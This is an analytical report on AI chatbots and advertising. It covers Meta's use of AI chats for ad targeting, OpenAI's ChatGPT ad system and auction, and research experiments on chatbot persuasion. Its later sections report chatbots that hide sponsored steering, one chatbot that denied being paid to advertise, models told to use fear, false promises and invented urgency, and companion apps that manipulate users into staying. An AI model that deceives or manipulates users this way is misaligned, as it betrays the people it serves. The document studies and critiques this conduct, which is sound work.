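The organisations call this use of the conversations deceptive because people reasonably expect a private chat with an assistant to stay out of advertising. Meta launched its AI assistants in September 2023 and announced the change only two years later. The organisations also object that the email to users contained only a brief notice. But Meta began notifying people ten weeks before the change and excluded their earlier chats, so the claim that it concealed the plan is fairly weak. Their stronger objection is that Meta did not let people refuse the change.

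Their complaint about clarity has better support. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares the old and new policies. The comparison, done for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, found that Facebook had removed an explanation of what shapes the feed and details of the information it uses to choose ads. The new policy still lists broad categories of data, but a reader can't tell from them why a particular ad appeared.

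The claim of unfairness depends on whether the practice causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Meta can reply that people don't have to use the chatbot, though this is less convincing if the chatbot is part of the search bar. The organisations wrote their letter before the change took effect, so the harms it lists, including loss of privacy, discrimination, and people becoming afraid to speak freely, were predictions. Meta's announcement includes no measurement of the benefits either.

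The organisations also cite a 2020 FTC order against Meta, then called Facebook. The order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified practice, document its safeguards, and keep records that the FTC can examine. The organisations asked the FTC to say publicly whether it had reviewed Meta's assessment of this change. They also want companies to get adults' explicit consent before using conversations for ads, and the FTC to ban the use of minors' conversations altogether.

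### Regulators' responses and later changes

Meta went ahead on schedule. Gizmodo wrote in January 2026 that it was unclear whether the FTC would act. The FTC had still not announced any enforcement by June, according to NuTech Digital's *Meta AI Chats & Ads Update* (2026), but this is a marketing agency's blog post, so it is a weak source. The lack of enforcement doesn't show that the FTC found the practice lawful.

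US Senator Ed Markey also questioned Meta and six other AI companies about advertising and chatbots, asking for answers by 12 February 2026, according to his office. In his published letter, he warned that companies could use chatbots to profile people further, which might lead to discrimination, and could disguise ads as ordinary conversation.

In *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026), published in June, Meta said it would use people's activity on other businesses' sites and apps, which it already used for ads, to personalise their feeds and its AI's answers. The change was due to start in July in the US and some other countries. Buying a tent elsewhere can therefore affect what the chatbot tells a person, just as chatting with it about hiking can affect the ads they see.

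At the same time, Meta withdrew a setting that let people disconnect this outside activity from their accounts, but kept one that controls whether the activity personalises what they see. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that switching off personalisation doesn't stop Meta from collecting the data.

Meta made a different choice for Muse, an AI agent that can shop and carry out other tasks for its user. The company says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse doesn't share people's conversations with Meta's ad systems. Meta can evidently offer a personal assistant without using its chats for ads, which weakens the argument that such use is the natural next step. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* notes that the separation is only a company policy for now. Meta plans a version that encrypts each person's data with a key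 that only they hold, which would make the promise much harder to break.

*Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Muse reached the UK on 24 November 2026, with partners including Argos and Marks & Spencer. Before the launch, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, told Meta that people must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) adds that Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. That agreement covers Muse and doesn't permit Meta to use British users' Meta AI chats for ads.

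### Checking the claims and measuring the effect

Open Terms Archive's comparison confirms that Meta changed what its policy allows, but it cannot be used to determine how often a chat changes an ad or whether the exclusions work.

Outsiders could test both without access to Meta's software. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, describes the usual method for such an audit. Researchers choose a question, design user profiles and sequences of actions to match it, have people or automated accounts carry them out, and record what the platform shows. To test Meta, researchers could set up similar accounts and have half talk to Meta AI about hiking and half about cooking. All the accounts would have to avoid searching for boots or lingering over hiking posts, because those actions would also affect the ads. If the hiking accounts saw more ads for boots, the chats would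 be the likely cause. The researchers could repeat the test with a health problem, which should make no difference to the ads if Meta's exclusion works.

Such an audit would measure which ads people see but not what they buy. Meta's figures for its ad systems as a whole don't isolate the effect of chats. In November 2025, before Meta began using the conversations, its engineers reported that GEM had improved ad performance. Ryze AI's *Ads in Meta AI*, a vendor's guide, cites Meta's claim that its AI campaign tools improve advertisers' return on spending by 22%, but says advertisers cannot separate out the effect of AI conversations on their results.

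Meta could measure that effect by ignoring the chats of a random half of its users when it selects ads. The table gives invented results for people who have chatted about hiking.

| Per 1,000 people | Meta uses their chats | Meta ignores their chats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy boots after clicking an ad | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Buy boots without clicking an ad | 20 | 35 | −15 |
| All who buy boots | 60 | 50 | 10 |

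A bootmaker that counted only purchases made after a click on an ad would credit the chats with 25 extra sales. The true gain is 10, because the other 15 buyers would have bought boots without clicking one. This error is especially likely with chat data, since people who ask a chatbot about hiking boots may already have decided to buy some.

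## How ChatGPT selects and shows advertising

OpenAI places ads in the chat itself, below ChatGPT's answers, whereas Meta uses AI chats to choose ads that appear elsewhere in its apps. OpenAI announced its first test on 16 January 2026, two days after Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). The test began in the US on 9 February, according to a technical guide by ShiftArray. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the ads had reached 89 countries by 22 October.

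OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) reports tens of thousands of advertisers and ad revenue at an annual pace of $1 billion. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the company's goal is $100 billion by 2030. That is a hundred times the August pace, so OpenAI has a strong reason to show more ads or more effective ones.

ChatGPT may show ads to people on the free plan or Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not to those on Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise plans. According to *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), an OpenAI help page for advertisers, the company also excludes accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18, partly by predicting users' ages. A 16-year-old wrongly classified as an adult could therefore still see ads.

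### From a conversation to an ad

OpenAI's *Engineering* blog published a technical account of the system, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, on 21 October 2026. EconoTimes described the main steps the next day. An example OpenAI gives advertisers can illustrate these steps. In it, a chat about building a fence is followed by an ad for a cedar privacy panel.

The system first turns the conversation into search queries, such as "cedar panels for a garden fence", and into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Real embeddings are long, but two numbers are enough to show how the matching works. Suppose the first number stands for gardening and the second for sport. The fence chat gets (0.9, 0.1), an ad for cedar panels gets (0.8, 0.2) and an ad for running shoes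 gets (0.1, 0.9). A common way to compare two embeddings is to multiply the numbers in each position and add the results:

chat and panels = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

chat and shoes = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Comparing every chat with every ad would be slow, so the system uses an index that quickly finds ads whose numbers are similar to the chat's, though it may miss a few good matches.

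A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this task then interprets the chat and nominates ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes it as interpreting what a user wants over several messages. Earlier messages matter because people rarely put everything in their last one. Someone might complain about a neighbour's floodlight, ask how high a fence can be without planning permission, and then ask which wood lasts longest. The whole conversation suggests an ad for tall, solid panels rather than the timber that the last question alone would suggest.

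Other software checks each candidate for eligibility, relevance and engagement. It applies OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting, keeps each campaign within its budget, and removes duplicates. An auction, rather than the language model, then decides which ad appears and what it costs. The system can still drop the winner if the ad seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Finally, another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

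Advertisers have only loose control over where their ads appear. They can supply "context hints" describing the conversations or topics where their product might be relevant, but these don't guarantee a place in any particular conversation. In search advertising, a fencing company can bid on the words "fence panels", whereas in ChatGPT, OpenAI's system writes the queries that ads must match. Advertisers can't see those queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report which prompts led to their ads, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026).

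Keeping the queries secret protects users, since a query such as "divorce lawyer for a parent of two in Leeds" could reveal a lot about them. But advertisers then cannot tell why their ad appeared or whether it appeared in a sensible place.

### What the auction rewards

OpenAI uses what it calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only about as much as the second-highest bid. Adding a weight for relevance means that a company can't win simply by offering the most money. In the standard version, each ad gets a score:

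score = maximum bid × relevance

The ad with the highest score wins, and the advertiser pays the lowest price that would still have won:

price = second-highest score / winner's relevance

The table applies this to the fence chat, with invented bids and relevance ratings.

| Ad | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar fence panels | $4.00 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Garden furniture | $3.50 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
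| Running shoes | $5.00 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The panel ad wins, although the shoe company bid more. The panel company pays 2.1/0.9, or about $2.33, for a click, well below its maximum of $4.00. If its ad's relevance had been 0.6, the ad would still have won, with a score of 2.4, but the company would have paid $3.50. Advertisers therefore save money by making ads that fit the conversation, which is also better for users than seeing an ad for shoes.

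How well this serves users depends on what OpenAI counts as relevance. OpenAI says on its help page that it selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can ask the system to aim for views, clicks or "conversions", such as purchases. To aim for purchases, the system has to predict what the user will do next. A high predicted chance of a purchase may mean that the product suits the user, that the ad's claims are exaggerated but effective, or that the user has already chosen cedar panels and needs no ad for them.

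This auction is closer than Meta's system to the market that Chaudhary and Penn predicted in *Beware the Intention Economy*. In both, software infers a person's plan from a conversation, and companies compete to reach that person. Unlike in their prediction, the companies don't learn what the plan is, and the assistant doesn't work the winning product into its reply.

### Keeping ads out of the answer

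According to the advertising principles in its August post, OpenAI labels ads and keeps them separate from answers, doesn't let advertising influence the answers, doesn't give advertisers people's private conversations, and lets users control how it personalises ads.

The technical design supports the promise about answers. EconoTimes reports that the advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the replies. This separation prevents a fault in the ad system from delaying an answer and makes it harder for a bid to affect an answer by accident. If one model wrote the answer and chose the ad, it might praise cedar over steel because a cedar company had paid, and even its developers could find that hard to detect. Researchers have tested chatbots that mix ads into their answers.

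An outside analysis, described in April by AI Beat (2026), found that ads reach the user in the same stream of data as the words of the answer. This finding concerns delivery, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of how the two systems produce ads and answers.

Keeping the ad software separate from ChatGPT wouldn't prevent OpenAI from training the model in ways that serve advertising. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust answers to put accuracy before profit if a company trained its model to generate advertising revenue. For example, OpenAI could train ChatGPT to suggest buying things more often. This would create more places for ads without favouring any one advertiser or connecting the two systems during a conversation. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done so, and its principles appear to forbid it.

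An ad can also benefit from the answer above it. If ChatGPT has just carefully explained why cedar resists rot, an ad for cedar panels directly below may look like part of the advice, even if it is labelled. The neutral introduction could add to this impression, because a language model writes it too.

Outsiders could test part of the promise by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times, before and during a company's ad campaign, and counting how often its answers recommend that company. They would also need to do the same for similar companies that weren't advertising, since an update to ChatGPT could change its recommendations for other reasons. This test could detect favouritism towards an advertiser, but not a general tendency to steer users towards buying things.

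OpenAI's own evidence is about how users react to the ads. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a notice that OpenAI revises as the programme grows, reported in a March 2026 update that there was no effect on the company's measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. In August, OpenAI said these measures had remained strong. A low dismissal rate is weak evidence of approval, because people may ignore an ad without dismissing it. A measure of trust also would not show whether the trust was deserved, since users could be equally trusting if an ad had influenced the answer without their noticing.

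### Which personal data the ads use

ChatGPT uses the current conversation to select every ad. For some users, depending on their country and settings, it also uses other information.

According to ShiftArray, OpenAI's documentation in June 2026 said that ads drew on past chats, memory and earlier responses to ads only if the user's personalisation setting was on. OpenAI's August post said that this use also depended on the user's country, but didn't list the countries where it applies. Its October help page still makes the use depend on the user's settings, and describes the additional information only as "select signals from a user's broader ChatGPT experience".

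The table brings together the kinds of information involved.

| Information | When OpenAI's ad system uses it |
|---|---|
| The current conversation | For everyone who sees ads |
| The user's wider ChatGPT activity | In some countries, if the user has personalisation on |
| Custom audiences | If an advertiser chooses this kind of targeting |
| Actions on advertisers' sites and apps | If the advertiser has set up tracking |

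Suppose Dana, the runner from the earlier example, asks ChatGPT for a birthday cake recipe. She might see ads for baking tins with personalisation off. If it is on, her chats about sore knees could in principle lead to an ad for running shoes, unless OpenAI treats those chats as sensitive. The system still uses the current chat if she switches off the use of past chats and memory, as i-SCOOP points out in a guide to the ads. To avoid that, she would have to turn ads off. When the test began in February 2026, OpenAI said that free users could do this by accepting fewer free messages a day instead of paying for Plus or Pro.

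OpenAI lets advertisers target custom audiences, as well as places and devices. In online advertising, a custom audience is usually a list of people, such as past customers, that a company supplies and the platform matches to its own accounts. These audiences don't come from conversations, so a shoe company could use one to reach people who had bought from it before, regardless of what they had told ChatGPT.

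OpenAI also receives information after a user clicks on an ad. Buchodi, in *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, examined traffic from phones whose owners had consented to the research. Each ad carried four encrypted tokens that linked a click in ChatGPT to later activity on the seller's site, where tracking software reported to OpenAI which products the person viewed. OpenAI describes its tracking tools as important for both measuring and optimising campaigns, so the results also help determine how the system places later ads.

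OpenAI says that advertisers receive neither conversations nor personal details. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) presents the company's measurement tools as a way to understand a campaign's results without them. But a click can still suggest what a person's chat was about. According to OpenAI's help page, advertisers can add tracking codes to their links, and a lender could run one campaign with hints about home repairs and another with hints about missed payments. When someone arrives through the second link, the lender can guess, without seeing the chat, that it was about debt. The guess will sometimes be wrong, because OpenAI doesn't follow the hints exactly.

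### Keeping ads away from sensitive conversations

OpenAI's policies bar ads from conversations about mental health and self-harm, politically sensitive content, regulated goods and "vulnerable user journeys", according to ShiftArray. A user who clearly wants to buy something may therefore still see no ads. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes safeguards that assess whether each conversation is suitable for ads, which are meant to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable people.

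This rule is stricter than a ban on using sensitive information, because it removes the ad altogether. Meta leaves certain subjects out when it selects ads but can still show the person other ads.

NYU Stern's centre questions whether a language model can identify sensitive subjects among billions of highly personal questions. For example, WeightWatchers advertises in ChatGPT, and a question about eating fewer calories could come from someone who wants to lose weight or from someone with an eating disorder. The difference may only become clear several messages later, after an ad has appeared.

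At this scale, even a small error rate could put ads in many sensitive conversations. If, hypothetically, people had a million sensitive conversations a day on plans with ads and the filter recognised 99% of them, the other 10,000 could still carry ads. A stricter filter would miss fewer, but it would also remove ads from harmless chats and reduce OpenAI's revenue. Health is a common subject. Three in five Americans had recently used AI tools for questions about health or healthcare, according to an OpenAI survey cited in Goldman's article.

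### What outsiders can see

Because ads appear only on the free and cheapest plans, people who can't afford a more expensive plan are more likely to see them. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on these plans. Such an analysis needs records from many users, because one person's screen can't show whether people of another age, income or place would have seen the same ad.

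Other outside data cast doubt on how well the matching works. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that the system found places for ads and produced clicks at a reasonable rate, but that problems arose after people clicked. That would fit a system that predicts clicks better than purchases. The August report predates OpenAI's October account of its system, and the matching may have improved since.

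In November, OpenAI signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers use the two companies' software to set budgets, place bids and run ads across many sites. A larger pool of ads makes a good match more likely, but pressure to fill every space could also lead OpenAI to accept weaker matches and show more irrelevant ads.

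### Whether the ads change what people buy

Most of the published results don't measure uplift. The October announcement of visual ads includes a result from WeightWatchers, which paid 15.3% less for each customer credited to ChatGPT ads than for each one credited to its search ads. The cost of each additional customer may be higher. If a company spends $2,000 on ads and its software credits them with 100 purchases, each credited purchase costs $20. But if 60 of those people would have bought anyway, the ads produced only 40 additional purchases, at $50 each.

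Several companies point to the share of people who are new to them. For Portland Leather, 93% of visitors from ChatGPT ads were new. This makes it less likely that the ads only reached existing customers, but a new visitor may have been about to buy anyway. ChatGPT's answer could also have persuaded the person before the ad appeared. If someone reads its explanation of how to choose a leather bag and then clicks on an ad for one, the advertiser's records show only the click.

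OpenAI is working with three measurement companies on experiments in which an advertiser shows ads in some areas, withholds them in others, and compares total sales. These totals include purchases by people who saw an ad and bought later without clicking. But ordinary differences between areas can easily hide a small effect, so the method needs many areas or a large campaign.

WorkMagic, one of the three companies, reported a statistically significant increase in sales for Dose, a wellness brand, with 67% of the additional purchases coming from new customers. This is the most relevant published result because it concerns sales that would not have happened without the ads. We can't work out the number of additional purchases from this percentage.

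### Talking to an advertiser's agent

MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now change an ad's headline, translate its text, resize its images and alter where its link leads, and that some advertisers are uneasy about giving up this control. OpenAI is also introducing a tool that adapts an ad's wording to the conversation. The system then tailors how it persuades each person as well as choosing the ad, so two people could see different arguments for the same fence panel, one about privacy and the other about price.

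OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents on 16 September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. The test covers some advertisers in the US, according to a Korean news report whose title translates as *ChatGPT ads go beyond banners to become conversational* (최, 2026). Users can ask the agent about a product's specifications and uses, compare products, and go on to the company's website.

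OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chat. In the fence example, the panel company's agent would not see the user's earlier complaint about the neighbour's floodlight, but the user might well repeat it when the agent asks what the fence is for.

An ordinary ad can't respond to a reader who thinks the panels cost too much. An agent can ask about the budget, offer a cheaper panel or explain why the expensive one lasts longer. Each of the user's replies gives it more information about what might change their mind, so it can build a user model during the sale. A shop assistant can do this too, but one company's agent can talk to thousands of people at once.

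A Sponsored Agent can help users by answering specific questions, such as whether a panel fits a sloping garden, and users choose to click on it. It is similar to a shop assistant, but customers in a shop can see who employs the assistant, whereas a Sponsored Agent appears inside a product that people use for impartial help. In April, before OpenAI announced the test, The Next Web (2026) objected to a planned format of this kind because it "mimics the interface the user came to ChatGPT to have". It argued that conversational ads could blur the line between paid and unpaid content more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried.

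The label and the separate conversation reasonably answer that objection at the start, when the user has just clicked on an ad, but they may become less effective as the conversation continues. After ten helpful replies about posts and drainage, a user may stop thinking of the agent as a seller, and the agent may then recommend the more expensive panel. OpenAI could test this by asking people at the end of a conversation whom the agent represented, and by comparing their purchases with those of people who saw only the ordinary ad.

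## Experiments in which a chatbot sells, asks for donations or delays a goodbye

OpenAI keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers, but several research teams have tested what happens when a chatbot tries to sell things in its answers. Their experiments involve three features that are easy to confuse. A chatbot can fit its words to the person (personalisation), talk with them instead of showing fixed text (conversation), and hide that it is trying to influence them (concealment). Researchers have to change one feature and hold the other two constant to measure its effect, and few have done this.

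### Ads inside the answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its answers. They later published the study in a journal as *Ads That Talk Back*.

A language model first sorted each request into one of 576 subjects. For example, a request to plan a trip to Seoul went under tourist destinations. The model also used the chat to write a profile of the user's likely age, job, interests and personality, and added to it during the conversation. The software then chose one of ten products listed for the subject, and the chatbot recommended it in an answer written to suit the profile. One participant replied "you're psychic!" after the chatbot correctly inferred that they had a postgraduate degree.

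The team recruited 179 people online and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each person spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some used a chatbot without ads, some used one with unlabelled ads, and some used one with ads and a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Roughly half used the model GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5, so each of the six groups had only about 30 people.

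Most people who got ads noticed products or brands in the answers (67% to 88%, depending on the group), but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only four people clicked it. About 18 asked the chatbot about the ads instead. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), people who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated it as more credible and helpful than those who used it without ads, partly because some mistook the product links for sources. Yet the ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks. Labelling the ads lowered people's ratings and trust, but GPT-4o with labelled ads still scored higher for helpfulness and credibility than GPT-4o without ads.

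Tang and Shin write that the ads influenced people's choices of products. Their evidence is mostly what participants said about themselves, and nobody had to buy anything. For example, 21 people said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life, but that count includes people who saw no ads. All the ads were personalised, so the study can't show whether the profiles made the ads more effective.

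### Steering people towards a sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles to receive after the study. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books in each set of results as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

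About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they could identify the sponsored books afterwards. The detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

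| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

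Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot raised the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade shoppers raised the share by another 34.4 points. In a group of 100 shoppers using the persuasive chatbot, only 22 would report any bias. The five models did not differ significantly.

Telling the models to hide their persuasion made it less effective, because they toned down their sales talk. The concealed version still persuaded 14 more people in every 100 than the neutral chatbot did, and only 15 in 100 reported any bias. A company could reasonably prefer this version if it cared more about avoiding complaints than about sales.

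### Whether the label helped

The warning and labels together reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the size of the groups, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless. The team also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so people were not randomly assigned to see labels. But more than half of the people who had both a warning and a label still chose a sponsored book, so most of the influence remains even with a label.

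Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't apply it to what the chatbot was telling them. The label marked a book as sponsored, but it didn't indicate that the chatbot had praised that book and played down the others to benefit the sponsor. ChatGPT's ads differ in that the label marks a separate box below the answer.

The labelled group's detection scores may be low partly because the survey asked about bias. Someone who saw an openly sponsored book might not have thought of the sponsorship as bias.

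### Whether people regretted their choice

After choosing, each person could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had really convinced people, because, they reason, people it had only pressured would have taken the dollar.

The team then revealed which books were sponsored and let people change their minds. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. These groups included the labelled group, whose members had seen the labels all along. The share fell by only 1.2 points among people who had used the search page, which could be chance.

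However, the design made regret unlikely. All the books came from two readers' lists of the best books of recent decades, and the software chose the sponsored ones at random, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest. A company that pays for promotion may be selling something people would not otherwise choose. Participants also got the books free, and a choice between two good free books is probably easier to influence than a choice of mortgage.

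### How the chatbots persuaded, with and without instructions

The persuasive chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and tailored its description to the reader far more often. Outright false claims were rare, appearing in about 3% more of the descriptions of sponsored books than of other books.

The tactics most closely linked to success made the other books look worse, either by adding caveats or by describing them flatly. For instance, a chatbot might describe a sponsored thriller at length and say only that another book starts slowly. Personalising the description came third. These links do not prove that the tactics worked, because the models chose when to use them. A reader already leaning towards the sponsored book may have led the chatbot to give more personal descriptions.

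A chatbot may also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told it to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) tested five models in 6,000 simulated conversations. The models were instructed to be persuasive in only some of them. The conversations began with questions adapted from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. Another model checked the replies against a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

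Of 7,657 chatbot replies written without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique. Appeals to logic were the most common, appearing in 69% of replies. In conversations about mental health, 53% of replies offered encouragement. Only 63% of human comments on the same Reddit posts contained a persuasion technique, and people relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

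The figure is nearly 100% mainly because the list is so broad. It includes giving a reason, citing evidence and encouraging someone, and useful advice usually does at least one of these. The audit therefore shows that chatbots argue for what they say, but not that they favour a product or a company. Because the users were simulated, it also can't show whether the replies changed anybody's mind or behaviour.

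### Decisions about money and health

Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Six experiments concerned financial or health decisions, and three, one per country, concerned public policy.

Each person either talked to the chatbot for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards. Both the chatbot and the cards argued for one side. One version of the chatbot was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. Another had the same hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or make up information. Comparing these two versions helps separate manipulation from ordinary one-sided argument.

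In the financial task, people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. After the conversation or the cards, they could change the split and then risk a real bonus of about $1 on their plan. Both versions of the chatbot were better than the cards at getting people to switch to the promoted fund, and people who talked to either version were more likely to risk the bonus. The manipulative instructions significantly affected only how many people moved further towards a fund they already preferred.

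The bonus is a weaker test of steering than it may seem, because people were betting on whatever plan they had chosen. A conversation that left them feeling better informed would have raised the number of bets even without changing their choice of fund. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that discussing the details with the chatbot may have engaged people more than reading cards did.

The health task gave people a choice between two fictional supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works quickly but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The chatbot with manipulative instructions made more people switch than the cards or the other chatbot did. The chatbot without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the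 supplement, or agreed to consult a health adviser.

Gemini's safety training on health may explain some of this, since people found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful in this task. The health cards were also a stronger comparison, because they included reviews supposedly from other users and were more persuasive than the cards in the other tasks.

The team counted manipulative tactics only in the conversations about public policy. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies when it had the manipulative instructions and 8.8% when it did not, yet the two versions changed people's views and actions about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A safety test that only counts such tactics could therefore give a wrong estimate of a chatbot's influence. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so findings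 from one country may not apply to another.

These experiments compared a chatbot with fixed text on cards, so they provide evidence about the effect of conversation, but the chatbot's arguments also differed from those on the cards. The experiments did not test personalisation. Both versions of the chatbot concealed their goal.

### Appeals for donations

Many people would consider a fundraising chatbot's cause good even if they disliked its method. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. The chatbots covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, with about 45 people talking to each.

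The combined personality had no effect on what people decided to give. But people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot tended to donate more, although they felt worse, felt less attached to the cause, and judged the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent.

This result is puzzling because people who trusted the chatbot more were generally more likely to donate. One explanation is that pessimistic language made people feel bad and they gave money to feel better. Genç and colleagues interpret the result similarly, and they warn that designers could exploit this effect. If this explanation is right, a charity also could not rely on donors' opinions of its chatbot to tell whether the method was acceptable.

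The team had predicted the opposite, that optimistic chatbots would raise more money, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a conversation raises more than a leaflet. The team also fixed the chatbots' personalities in advance and did not match them to the donor.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested personalisation without any conversation. They showed people six short social media posts, each asking for money for a different cancer charity, and let them divide a bonus of $0.10 between the charities and themselves. The language model GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one suited somebody quite different,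 so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion. Participants didn't know who had written the posts or that some were personalised.

In both experiments, with 658 and 642 people, the language model's posts raised more money than the human ones, though the differences were small. In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students and graduates in the behavioural sciences. In the second, they were members of the public, who wrote the personalised posts for people like themselves and could earn more if their posts did well. Neither group were professional fundraisers, so the results don't show that the model would outperform a good fundraising agency.

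The results for personalisation were less consistent. Posts written for the wrong kind of person did worse in the first experiment, and correctly personalised posts did better in the second. A charity with an unreliable user model could therefore lose money by personalising its appeals. The six posts also competed for the same ten cents, so one charity's post could gain at another's expense without making anyone more generous.

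### Personalised ads on Meta's platforms

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion with paid ads on Meta's platforms, where people can scroll past a message that they would have to read in an experiment. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.1 wrote versions for four demographic groups. Some versions changed the tone, some added themes that might interest the group, and some emphasised different parts of the original material.

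The personalised ads did not get significantly more engagement than the ordinary ones, and certain kinds of personalisation reduced engagement among some groups. People's opinions in surveys also sometimes differed from how they behaved when they saw the ads. This is a reason to be cautious about the high ratings people gave the chatbot with hidden ads in the study by Tang and colleagues.

Meta's system shifted delivery of the personalised ads towards their intended audience by up to 8% without any instruction to target a group, apparently in response to cues in the text. The engagement results are therefore harder to interpret, because two versions of an ad may have reached different people.

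The test is good evidence that rewriting an ad for a broad group, such as young women, adds little in practice. It is much weaker evidence about a chatbot that knows one person's plans and can answer objections. The ads were fixed text, the models are now old, and the test measured engagement rather than purchases.

### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what such apps do when a user says goodbye.

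In records from three chatbots, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some very long ones. A goodbye gives an app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

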